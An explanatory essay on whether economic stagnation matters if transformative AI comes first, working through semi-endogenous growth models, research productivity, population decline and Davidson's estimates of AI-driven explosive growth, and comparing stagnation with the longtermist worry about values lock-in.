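# Does economic stagnation matter if transformative AI arrives first, or is values lock-in the greater long-term concern?

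## What the question asks

World income per person has risen about fourteenfold over the past two hundred years. It barely moved for most of history before that, so sustained growth is recent and nothing guarantees that it will continue. Some who worry that it might stop are longtermists, who give great moral weight to how present actions affect the distant future. The philosopher William MacAskill stated the premise in *What We Owe The Future* (2022): "Future people count. There could be a lot of them." On that view, a few centuries without progress matter mostly for their effect on everything that comes after. But advanced AI may arrive before growth stops. It could replace the worry about growth with the worry that whoever controls the AI will fix the values of the civilisation that follows.

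### The terms

Stagnation means a long period, decades or more, in which world income per person grows very slowly or not at all for reasons other than a global catastrophe. One definition in the debate sets the threshold at 0.5% a year. At that rate, income takes about 139 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2%. The definition excludes catastrophes such as nuclear war, which would also stop growth, because the remedy for those is to prevent the catastrophe itself.

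Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-term Projections of the World Economy*, found that existing studies generally agree on slower growth in global GDP per person over the coming decades, as populations age, technology advances more slowly and investment weakens. This slowdown is not yet stagnation, because growth can decline for a long time before it reaches half a percent.

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. The definition is vaguer than it looks. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered it misunderstood it. Karnofsky had given examples, such as AI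 that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs or makes major contributions to science. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it was still far from obvious what a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would amount to.

Karnofsky later narrowed his focus, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, to systems that could automate the human work behind scientific and technical advance, which is what matters for a dispute about growth. The useful sense of transformative AI is therefore AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in particular by doing most research and other work. But defining AI by its effect on the economy partly answers in advance whether it would revive growth, so it is safer to ask how an AI able to do most research would affect growth. Some writers instead use the term AGI,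 artificial general intelligence, for a system able to do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. AGI could exist for some years before the economy changed much.

Values lock-in is a state in which the values that guide a civilisation, good or bad, are very likely to stay fixed for a very long time. Eric Schliesser's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes MacAskill's comparison of history to molten glass, which can still take many shapes but may at some point set into something beautiful or deformed. The fear is that society will become fixed early, around values that later generations would have had good reason to reject. AI makes this more plausible because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a regime could store and copy AI supporters whose loyalty never wavers.

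A temporary stagnation mostly delays a good future, while a values lock-in changes which future arrives. Longtermists call a lasting change in how good the future is a trajectory change. A lock-in would be one, and so would a stagnation that never ended. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a forum essay, counts indefinite stagnation as an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. That argument depends on the stagnation being indefinite, since three hundred years of stagnation followed by a recovery would not destroy humanity's potential unless something went badly wrong in the meantime.

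### Two camps with different fears

The worry about stagnation belongs mainly to progress studies, a loose movement of writers and researchers who want to know what causes progress and how to get more of it. It did not start with longtermists. In *If progress has stalled, we need to know why*, Jason Crawford, a writer in the movement, cites the economist Tyler Cowen's book *The Great Stagnation* for the claim that Western growth has already slowed from its peak in the first half of the twentieth century.

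Max Daniel (2021), in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, compared the progress studies movement with the longtermists in effective altruism ("EA"), which looks for the most effective ways to do good. Both camps agree that the Industrial Revolution did an enormous amount for human well-being. Progress advocates see science slowing down and think growth may end. Longtermists note that progress also brought the hydrogen bomb, and they fear mismanaged progress more than stagnation. They want to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. They also tend to think that AI will accelerate growth anyway, so Daniel's comparison already contained the outline of the later argument about stagnation.

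Some of the disagreement depends on how long one expects civilisation to last. If growth runs at 3% a year instead of 2% for 500 years, income doubles about 21 times instead of 14, which makes people roughly a hundred times richer at the end. If civilisation has only those 500 years, little else could matter as much. But Daniel argues that physical limits must end growth at familiar rates within thousands of years, perhaps hundreds. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, a faster start matters very little, and even a tiny change in the chance of reaching that long future outweighs it.

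Cowen seems to accept the logic but not the time span. In the comments on Max Daniel's post, Ben Eisenpress quotes a talk in which Cowen estimated that advanced civilisation would last another six or seven hundred years, though Cowen has called the estimate half joking. In the same discussion, Crawford hopes that civilisation will last for billions of years, but says he cares more about actual people than possible ones. He also doubts that slowing down makes anyone safer, since more knowledge and wealth may be the best protection. This last point is empirical, so a longtermist could accept it without changing any moral view.

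### Three questions in one

Someone who says "stagnation doesn't matter, because AI is coming, so worry about lock-in" has made three claims at once. They can come apart.

Whether transformative AI would come before stagnation depends on how soon such AI is developed and how quickly growth would fade without it. AI research needs money, chips and trained people, and a world that stops growing has less of each to spare. Early stagnation could therefore delay the technology that was expected to prevent it.

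**Would AI end stagnation?** AI might do most research, and growth in income per person could still stay low if something other than research held the economy back. Informed people disagree about this, and some have bet on it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager made in August 2026 on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump does not count. MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is one in five, so we can infer little more than that one side puts the chance above 20% and the other puts it below. The bet also doesn't separate the size of AI's effect from its timing, because Moll and Ho would win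 if AI did little for growth or if it raised growth greatly but not until 2035.

**Does effort do more good against stagnation or against a bad lock-in?** The answer depends on more than when AI will arrive. Even if AI arrives soon and raises growth, people might not be able to do much about which values it makes permanent. And someone who expects a century of slow growth first could still think that the values of the people who eventually build AI matter more than the delay.

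### Putting a size on the loss

A rough measure of how much stagnation should worry anyone comes from multiplying three quantities:

expected loss = probability of stagnation × expected length × harm per year

The *probability* is the chance that stagnation begins within some period, say this century. Both the timing of AI and its effect on growth bear on it. Write *a* for the chance that transformative AI comes first, *s* for the chance of stagnation if it does not, and *r* for the chance of stagnation even if it does. Then

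probability of stagnation = (1 − a) × s + a × r

With invented values of *a* = 0.6, *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0, the answer is 20%. Raising *r* to 0.2, to allow for the possibility that AI arrives but disappoints, increases the answer to 32%. People arguing about *a* can easily overlook *r*.

The *expected length* is the average duration of a stagnation once it has begun, and rare but very long cases can dominate that average. If a stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting 100 years and a 10% chance of lasting 5,000, its expected length is 590 years, even though it will most likely last only 100. Two people who agree about nearly everything else can therefore reach expected losses that differ several times over, because one of them gives more weight to very long stagnations. AI also affects the expected length, because if it arrives 50 years into a stagnation and restarts growth, the 5,000-year case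 never happens.

*Harm per year* is the hardest of the three to pin down. It includes people being poorer than they would have been, but longtermists mostly have in mind the chance, in each further year of stagnation, that a civilisation with dangerous weapons and no new defences destroys itself. Only the extra harm compared with a world that keeps growing counts. Since a growing world invents new dangers of its own, it isn't obvious that stagnation increases the risk rather than reducing it.

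Multiplying harm by years is also only approximate when the harm is a risk of catastrophe. An extra risk of 0.1% a year compounds to 9.5% over a century, close to the 10% that multiplication gives. Over a thousand years, multiplication gives 100%, but the true figure is 63%.

A bad lock-in has a similar product, but it could last far longer. Comparing the two products doesn't settle which problem should take priority, because that depends on how much a given amount of work would shrink each product.

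### Why steady growth needs ever more researchers

The fear that growth will fade has a simple piece of mathematics behind it. Economists who use semi-endogenous growth models assume that progress comes from research and that research gets harder as technology advances. They write this as an idea production function, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives in the form

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

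A is the level of technology. Economists measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. S is the number of researchers and α is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make technology grow a hundred times as fast. If it is ¾, they make it grow only about thirty times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for "fishing out", which means that people find the easy ideas first and the rest take more effort. If β is 3.2, the same number of researchers make technology grow only about a ninth as fast once it has doubled.

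Two steps lead from here to the result that matters.

In the first case, the number of researchers stays fixed. Their discoveries raise A, which shrinks the term A^(−β) and so lowers the growth rate. If growth starts at 1.25% a year and β = 3.2, it falls to half that rate after 25 years, 0.5% after about 38 years, and 0.25% after a century. Technology keeps improving, but its growth rate approaches zero. If income per person grew at the same rate as technology, its growth would drop below the 0.5% line in under forty years, even if the number of researchers never declined.

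Second, ask what would keep the growth rate steady. The product S^λ × A^(−β) has to stay constant, so S^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β. The former grows at λ times the growth rate of S, and the latter at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3.2, technology grows by 4% ÷ 3.2 = 1.25% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gets the same 1.25% with λ = ¾ and β = 2.4, since only the ratio of λ to β matters in the long run. The values are based on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated β at 3.1 with λ set to 1.

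Sustaining that 1.25% growth for a century multiplies technology by about three and a half but requires about fifty times as many researchers. Even growth of 0.5% a year needs a research workforce that expands by 1.6% a year forever. Human researchers can come only from a larger population or from a larger share of the population doing research, and that share cannot exceed 100%. AI that does research would add to S without more people being born or trained, and S could then grow much faster than any human population, as long as experiments and equipment did not become the bottleneck. In a report on long-run growth, Open Philanthropy found stagnation highly plausible, because these models predict slower growth as population growth slows. It also found it plausible that advanced AI could drive explosive growth, with world output rising by something like 30% a year or more.

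## Why economists expected growth to slow (to 2022)

Semi-endogenous models predict fading growth only if β is above zero. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a fixed rate for ever. Many influential growth models assumed that β was zero. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption against data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and rejected it. Most later arguments for a coming slowdown start from their result.

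### How fast ideas get harder to find

The test begins with a piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues calculated research productivity by dividing economic growth by a rough measure of the number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise would not count as extra research. For the whole US economy, they measured growth by total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has risen more than twentyfold. Research productivity has therefore halved about every 13 years, a fall of a little over 5% a year. At that rate, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

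The best-known case is the computer chip. From the early 1970s, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the end of the period studied, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Chips are the mildest case, even though an eighteenfold rise sounds like a sign of a field running out of ideas. Over roughly four decades, that rise is about 7% a year, while chip density grew by about 35% a year. When growth is steady and λ is 1, β is the first rate divided by the second, which gives 0.2. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) reports that the same method gives a β of about 3 for the US economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

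These exponents determine how much more research is needed to keep growth steady each time a technology becomes twice as good. Chips need only 15% more, the economy as a whole needs eight times as much, and corn and soybeans need between 64 and 128 times as much. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, halving about every ten years, but chips also improved far more each year.

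Bloom and colleagues studied single products to test a defence of β = 0. Some economists had argued that research looks less productive only because firms spread it over ever more products, while each product still gets as much research as before and improves just as fast. That argument fails if research gets harder within a single product line. Besides chips and crops, Bloom and colleagues looked at deaths from cancer and heart disease and at the records of individual firms, and they found β above zero almost everywhere.

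### Disputes about the measurement

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned that benchmark. Someone who adds the same absolute amount every year contributes a shrinking percentage without getting any worse at the job. This is a fair point for chips. Twenty doublings since 1971 have multiplied density by about a million, so even with 18 times as many researchers, each one now adds tens of thousands of times as much density as a researcher did then.

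The objection is weaker for the whole economy. Jones rewrites the equation in absolute terms, and the exponent on existing technology becomes 1 − β, or about −2. Each doubling of technology then cuts a researcher's absolute contribution to a quarter of what it was. In any case, the stagnation debate is about percentage growth. If absolute gains matter more, stagnation may be less bad than it sounds, but it's no less likely.

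Research effort and TFP are also hard to measure. Jones suspects that official figures miss a lot of research. Founding a company takes much the same kind of effort, but statisticians rarely count it. Most recorded R&D takes place in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of US workers. If the uncounted research was already large decades ago, total research effort has grown more slowly than recorded effort, and research productivity has fallen less than it appears. Jones allows that the true share of people doing research may not have risen at all. TFP is an imperfect measure of the contribution of ideas because it also changes when an economy uses its existing resources better or worse. It also misses part of that contribution, because US statisticians treat software and research as capital, like machine tools.

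The dispute was still open in 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) lists three rival readings of the evidence: that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, that the measurement is flawed, and that technology has become less disruptive while research is as efficient as ever. It notes that these alternatives have also been criticised.

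They also point out that different measures of research productivity move in different directions. They cite Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), who analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that researchers using language models produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on field and background. Measures of novelty and disruption show no comparable rise. Paper counts therefore make research look more productive, but long-run growth depends on how much each researcher adds to the economy, which paper counts measure poorly.

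Even if Bloom and colleagues are entirely right, stagnation doesn't follow. Growth is the product of research productivity and the number of researchers, and a rising number of researchers kept growth going through the decades in which research productivity fell. It is harder to know whether that number can keep rising fast enough to offset further declines.

### Where American growth came from

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. Jones divided that figure into five sources.

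| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More education per person | 0.5 | People can spend only part of their lives in school |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| More of the population in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| Better allocation of people and capital | 0.3 | Nothing is left to gain once allocation is ideal |
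| A larger population | 0.3 | No limit within the model |
| **Total** | **2.0** | |

Americans gained slightly under one year of schooling per decade during the twentieth century, and a year of schooling raises earnings by roughly 5% to 7%, which gives the education figure of about half a percent a year. The employment figure reflects women entering paid work, which helped raise the employed share of the population from about 55% to 62%.

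Jones's figure for better allocation is more of a guess, and he says he merely "pencils in" 0.3 points of growth a year. Hsieh and colleagues, whom he cites, estimated that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans added that much between 1960 and 2010, because more people ended up in jobs that suited their talents. Bils and colleagues found that allocation within US manufacturing had got worse, though much of that may be measurement error.

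Subtracting all of this from 2% leaves 1% a year for new ideas, which come from a larger population or a larger share of it doing research. Population growth raises income *per person* in this framework because any number of people can use an idea at once. A million office workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write the spreadsheet program once.

To split the 1% between population and research share, Jones needs to know how much income rises with the number of researchers. He calls this γ (gamma), and it corresponds to the ratio λ/β in the long-run growth formula. With β at about 3 and λ at 1, γ is about a third. If the labour force grows by 1% a year, population contributes 0.33 points, and the remaining 0.67 must come from a research share growing by 2% a year.

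This last step is open to some doubt, because Jones is using a single number to pin down two unknowns. He cites estimates of γ ranging from 0.7 to 1.3, by Arkolakis and colleagues and by Peters, based on European migration to the United States and on the resettlement of East Germans after the Second World War. Jones thinks these may be too high, since they could include activity that moved from one region to another. But if γ were 0.9, population growth of 1% a year would sustain income growth of 0.9% a year, and stagnation would look much more remote.

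### The ceilings

Every source of growth in the table except population has an arithmetical limit. Education is already close to its limit. Cohorts born in the 1970s received almost 14 years of schooling, and those born more recently seem to be getting slightly less.

Better researchers can substitute for more researchers only up to a point, because a fixed number of years in school makes each generation more productive by a fixed amount. For the quality of researchers to grow indefinitely, children whose parents have twice as much knowledge and skill would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school. Jones finds essentially no evidence that this happens.

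Once the temporary sources of growth end, only the 0.3 points from population growth remain. That is below the 0.5% line for stagnation, and it assumes the population keeps growing by 1% a year. Longtermists soon discussed the calculation. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a 2021 post on For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked with MacAskill on the stagnation argument, noted that 1.7 of the 2 points were temporary. In *One Cold Link*, Karnofsky found the reasoning sensible but cautioned that it relies on simple models and isn't settled science.

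How soon a ceiling starts to matter depends on how much room is left beneath it. Research is the biggest of the temporary sources, and the calculation is short:

years until the ceiling = ln(final share ÷ starting share) ÷ growth rate

Suppose 1% of the population does research and the share grows by 2% a year, the rate in Jones's decomposition. It reaches 6% after about 90 years, 15% after about 135 and 100% after about 230. The practical ceiling must be below 100%, since some people have to grow food and treat patients, but nobody knows where it is. This uncertainty matters less than one might expect, because a share growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. Raising the ceiling from 6% to 15% would therefore allow only about 45 more years of growth.

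If the share of people doing research starts lower, it can grow for longer. According to official figures, the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, or about 0.14%. If that share grew 2% a year, it would take nearly a century to reach 1%. The ceiling on research is therefore a reason to doubt that present growth can last for many centuries on human effort alone, but not to expect a sudden stop in the next few decades.

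Growth would slow gradually after the research share stopped rising. Jones gives a formula for how quickly an economy approaches its long-run growth rate. If β is 3 and growth from ideas starts at 1% a year, with a long-run rate of a third of a percent, growth falls halfway to that rate after about 29 years and drops below 0.5% after about 70. The result depends heavily on β. In Jones's own example, where growth falls from 2% towards 1%, the halfway point comes after 14 years if β is 3, but after 203 if the whole economy behaves like the chip industry.

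Research effort already appears to be growing more slowly. US research employment rose by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003, but by only 2.1% a year from then until 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. If those lower rates were permanent, long-run economic growth would fall by about a third. Adding China and Russia to the OECD figures removes most of the slowdown, leaving a drop from 3.2% to 3.0%. How reassuring that is depends on how much Chinese research advances the technological frontier and how much catches up with work done elsewhere, which Jones leaves open.

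He also describes how the number of researchers worldwide could rise three- or even sevenfold as China, India and other countries grow richer. If γ is a third, this would eventually make people 44% to 91% richer. If half of that effect came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

Women held fewer than 12% of US inventor positions in patent data as late as 2016. Jones cites an estimate by Brouillette that removing the barriers they face could raise annual growth by up to 0.3 percentage points for a century. The two gains may overlap, so adding them together could overstate the total. Even so, they could keep growth above 0.5% for generations, though not forever, because the supply of untapped talent will eventually run out.

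### What happens when the population shrinks

All of these calculations use a positive rate of population growth. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the same economist, Jones, examines what happens if the rate is negative. This was a plausible case. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to hold its size in the long run, slightly more than two because some children die before having children of their own. Between 2015 and 2020, women had on average 1.8 children in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

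Jones uses the idea production function from the semi-endogenous models, counts everyone as a potential source of ideas, and assumes the population shrinks at a constant rate η (eta). Progress slows because there are fewer people to find ideas and each idea is harder to find.

Setting β to zero isolates the first effect. If technology starts out growing at 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, technology grows by 1% at first, then 0.99%, then 0.98%, and so on. Although growth never quite stops, these rates add up to a finite total, so technology levels off at about 2.7 times its starting value.

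With β above zero it levels off sooner, at

final A = starting A × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

where g is the initial growth rate of technology. For β = 3 and λ = 1, with g and η both at 1%, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. For β = 2 and λ = ¾ it is about 1.9. People would therefore end up 60% to 90% richer than at the start, and then get no richer, while their numbers dwindled towards zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet".

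Growth slows well before technology reaches its final level. With those same values, growth falls below 0.5% within 22 to 32 years. Jones states that technology takes 85 to 133 years to cover half the distance to its final level, which matches his formula for a population shrinking by 0.5% a year. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, the formula gives about 50 to 75 years, because the faster decline leaves less progress to make.

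If knowledge also decayed, as it has in some past civilisations, living standards would eventually fall. Jones leaves this decay out of the main model.

With a constant population there is no such limit. If β = 3 and growth starts at 1%, people are about three times as rich after a thousand years and still getting richer. Jones calls the opposite of the Empty Planet the "Expanding Cosmos", in which population and income per person both grow exponentially for ever. Which one a civilisation ends up in depends on whether the average woman has slightly more or slightly fewer than 2.1 children.

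The contrast is stark over an infinite future but much weaker over a few centuries. In Jones's calibration of the Expanding Cosmos, the population grows by 1.16% a year but income per person grows by just 0.43%, which is stagnation by the 0.5% definition. With a constant population, growth also falls below 0.5% within a few decades. In these models, higher fertility keeps growth from ending, but fertility would have to be very high to keep growth fast.

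### Whether waiting could make the decline permanent

Jones then asks whether governments could raise fertility once they noticed the problem. When parents decide how many children to have, they don't take into account the ideas those children might contribute to everyone else. A planner who did would want more births and might pay people to have children.

But the value of those extra ideas depends on how much knowledge there is relative to the number of people. After a long decline, a small population has a huge stock of knowledge, and one more person adds almost nothing to it in percentage terms. Eventually even the planner no longer finds restoring growth worthwhile, and the best available path leads to the Empty Planet.

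In the calibrated model, this point comes when technology is growing by only 0.1% a year. If technology starts out growing by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, Jones's equations put that point about 240 years away. The trap also depends on what the planner is trying to maximise. Jones's planner maximises the welfare of a family line, but economists disagree about how to count people who would exist under one policy but not under another. If ideas matter less to the economy than he assumes, the planner may prefer a shrinking population from the outset.

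Jones stresses that he isn't making a forecast. He names three things that could keep fewer births from ending growth: AI that helps produce ideas, medical advances that nearly eliminate death, and groups that keep having many children.

### How likely a lasting decline is

In 2022, the United Nations projected that world population would grow from 8 billion to a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s, then decline slowly. Its 2024 revision lowered the peak to about 10.3 billion, in the mid-2080s. Some other demographers expect a peak below 10 billion.

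World population growth from 8 to 10.4 billion over sixty years is a little over 0.4% a year. With γ at a third, that supports long-run income growth of about 0.15% a year, half of what Jones's decomposition attributes to population. Population keeps rising for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations already born have not yet had children.

Fertility may be falling faster than the UN expected. In 2022 it projected that global fertility would fall to replacement level around the middle of the century, but Pethokoukis (2026), in *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, reports that fertility is probably below that level already. He quotes the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who know of no earlier time in human history when this happened, even during wars or pandemics.

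The main argument against permanent population decline is evolutionary. Average fertility conceals groups that have many children. If their children also have large families, through cultural or genetic inheritance, those groups will make up a growing share of the population until the total rises again. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who averaged more than seven children per woman in the data he cites. The argument requires only one group somewhere in the world to keep its fertility above replacement and retain enough of its children. A group averaging seven children per woman could lose up to 70% of them to the surrounding society without shrinking, compared with only 30% for a group averaging three.

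Fertility has fallen almost everywhere as people have grown richer, though, and it may fall in high-fertility groups too. Still, a permanent population decline would require that no such group sustain high fertility over many generations, which is a lot to assume. The argument therefore makes the Empty Planet unlikely as a final state, but it is a much weaker reason to rule out a long stagnation before then.

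A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 1% of the population belongs to a group that grows by 2% a year, while everyone else declines by 1% a year. The total population falls for about 130 years, to roughly 40% of its starting size, and then recovers. Suppose also that technology initially grows at 1% a year, with β = 3, λ = 1 and a fixed share of people in research. Technology growth drops below 0.5% a year after 23 years and stays there for about three centuries, by which time the population is more than seven times its original size.

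Even this assumes that the growing group produces researchers at the same rate as everyone else. A community that keeps its children in the group by limiting their contact with outside schools and careers might produce far fewer, and growth would then take even longer to recover.

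## Limits to growth and the case that AI would speed it up (2017 to 2021)

In all of these models, growth fades because research needs people, and an economy can't produce people on demand. If machines could do research, a richer economy could buy more of them. In 2017, Charles Jones, the economist behind the Empty Planet, worked out with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones what this would do to growth. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) took the idea further. It is the full report behind Open Philanthropy's view that stagnation and explosive growth are both plausible. Around the same time, MacAskill and Karnofsky made the simpler point that no growth rate can last, whether people or machines do the research.

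### Machines in place of researchers

Benjamin Jones explains the 2017 paper in GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, a webinar transcript. He and his co-authors treat AI as the latest stage of automation. Machines took over sugar beet harvesting and the calculations that NASA once paid people to do by hand, yet growth did not speed up, and a model of AI and growth should be able to explain why.

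Their explanation is that people spend a smaller share of their income on a task once machines have made it cheap. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while spending moved to health care, education and other work that is hard to improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In one version of the model, machines gradually take over almost every task, yet the growth rate does not change. Workers do a tiny share of the tasks but still receive about two-thirds of all income. If AI works like this, it would continue the existing trend without speeding up growth.

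Full automation would be different. If machines do all the work of producing goods, output depends only on technology and the stock of machines:

output = A × K

A is the level of technology, as before, and K is the number of machines. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output in new machines, and old ones don't wear out, the stock grows at a rate of s × A. With invented values of A = ⅓ and s = ¼, that is about 8% a year, rising to about 17% once technology has doubled. The growth rate keeps rising as long as technology improves, which the three economists call a "type one" growth explosion. In a "type two" explosion, machines also do the research, and output in the equations becomes infinite at a definite date.

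Benjamin Jones gives three reasons why neither may happen. Some tasks may resist automation. Good ideas may run out, however capable the machines looking for them are. And an economy may be held back by whichever essential task it does worst. Computing power has grown enormously for decades without economic growth speeding up, which he takes as a sign that something else is the constraint. He adds that the laws of physics may also matter. For example, if output depends on energy, thermodynamics limits how efficiently anyone can use that energy, and he believes current technology is already fairly close to the limit.

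### When growth accelerates

In the semi-endogenous models, even a huge increase in research does not end the threat of stagnation if it happens only once. Suppose AI multiplied research effort by a thousand overnight, and effort then stayed at the new level. Take β = 3 and λ = 1, with technology growing at 1% a year beforehand. Technology would become ten times better in 33 years, but by then growth would be back at 1%. It would drop below 0.5% after about 67 years, compared with 33 years if the number of researchers had stayed at its original level. The thousandfold increase would therefore delay stagnation by only about a third of a century, although people would be about ten times richer when it came.

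Lasting growth needs research effort that keeps rising, and Davidson argues that a feedback loop can supply it. Better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more AI systems, and those systems improve technology further.

The loop has to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. When the economy has 1% more machines, output rises by *u*% and research speeds up by *v*%. Both *u* and *v* are slightly below 1 even if machines can do every job, because production and research also need things in fixed supply, such as land.

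Now suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises by 1% directly. Investing a constant share of that output eventually gives the economy 1% more machines, which raise output by another *u*%, which pays for another *u*% of machines, and so on. The total rise is 1 + u + u² + …, or 1/(1 − u) per cent. Research effort then produces v/(1 − u) per cent more progress, while the next improvement has become β per cent harder. Growth accelerates if

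v / (1 − u) > β

If u and v are both 0.9 and β is 3, the left side is 9, so the condition holds easily. It fails in today's economy, where capital earns about 40% of income. That share suggests u and v are about 0.4, which makes the left side only 0.67. If u and v are equal, they must exceed 0.75 for the condition to hold. Davidson thought the capital share was unlikely to reach 75% within a couple of decades but could by 2100.

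The same condition shows why a constant research share is enough. Suppose the world always spends 2% of its output on research. If people do the research, better technology raises output and wages together, so 2% of output pays for about as many researchers as before, which isn't enough to keep growth steady. If machines do the research and u is 0.9, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 10%. The same 2% then buys 10% more research machines without anyone having to leave other work, while research has become only 3% harder.

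But AI has to do more than research for this to work. If people still make all the goods, *u* is zero, because extra machines add nothing to output. Even with *v* at 1, the condition becomes 1 > β, which Aghion and his co-authors write as φ > 0, where φ is 1 − β. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1, far too high to meet the condition. AI could therefore take over all the world's research and cause a burst of progress, and growth could still fade afterward.

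Davidson answers first that automating a task is itself a research problem, so AI that could do all research would probably work out how to automate the rest of the economy. His second answer is that progress gets harder much more slowly in the fields that matter most for building AI. For chips β is only about 0.2, and he cites an estimate equivalent to 0.15 for machine-learning software. The number of AI systems might then grow ever faster even if technology in general did not. This answer is less secure, because making chips also takes factories, electricity and raw materials, which come from parts of the economy where progress is slower.

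### History as evidence

Davidson thinks the loop has run before, with people in place of AI. Through most of history, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. World output grew by about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth in the richest countries settled at about 2% per person. In Davidson's view, AI would restart the loop because more output would mean more AI systems to come up with ideas.

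The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this by comparing five regions that had been cut off from one another for about ten thousand years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. But Eurasia also started with better plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not fully explain the ranking.

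Nobody has reliable figures for world output before about 1500, so growth may have been slow and roughly constant for thousands of years and then jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. Most papers on very long-run growth emphasise such a jump. If there was only one, another is still possible, but there is much less reason to expect a feedback loop to cause it.

### Davidson's odds

Davidson defines explosive growth as at least 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30%, the world economy would double about every two and a half years. In his detailed estimate, growth has to stay that high for more than ten years, which would make output at least 14 times as large. He put the chance of this starting before 2100 at about 30%.

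To reach his estimate, he first gave a 45% chance that by 2080 AI would be able to do any job that a top human worker could do remotely. If so, he thought it 80% likely that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and 75% likely that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying the three gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth from some other source brings it to about 28%. He warned that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

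He also gave about 8% to growth above 5% but short of an explosion, 25% to growth between 1.5% and 5%, and 40% to average growth in world income per person below 1.5%. (The figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than 100%.)

The last of these matters most for stagnation and fits the formula (1 − a) × s + a × r. Davidson put the chance that such AI arrives in time (*a*) at 45%, the chance of slow growth without it (*s*) at 65%, and the chance of slow growth with it (*r*) at about 13%. This gives a 42% chance of slow growth, with 36 points coming from futures in which the AI doesn't arrive in time. He counted growth of 1% or 1.4% as slow, so his chance of stagnation under the 0.5% definition would have been lower.

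Economists who forecast growth thought an explosion in growth was far less likely. In a 2018 survey on growth to 2100, their average forecast was 2.1% a year per person, and none gave average growth above 6% even a 10% chance. The survey showed them only twentieth-century growth data and did not mention AI, so it is weak evidence about what AI would do. The economist William Nordhaus looked in US data up to 2014 for early signs of an explosion. Five of his seven tests pointed against one, and the other two suggested a date around 2100. As a result, Davidson lowered his odds of an explosion before 2040 but hardly changed them for the second half of the century.

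### Are the models stretched too far?

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objects that economists built these equations to describe modern growth, not to make such forecasts, and still disagree about which model explains even modern growth. A model in which output is A × K is notoriously fragile, because growth fades if returns to capital are slightly below 1 and output goes to infinity if they are slightly above. Hammond regards such models as toys and sees no reason to think that numbers estimated from human researchers would hold in a world full of artificial ones.

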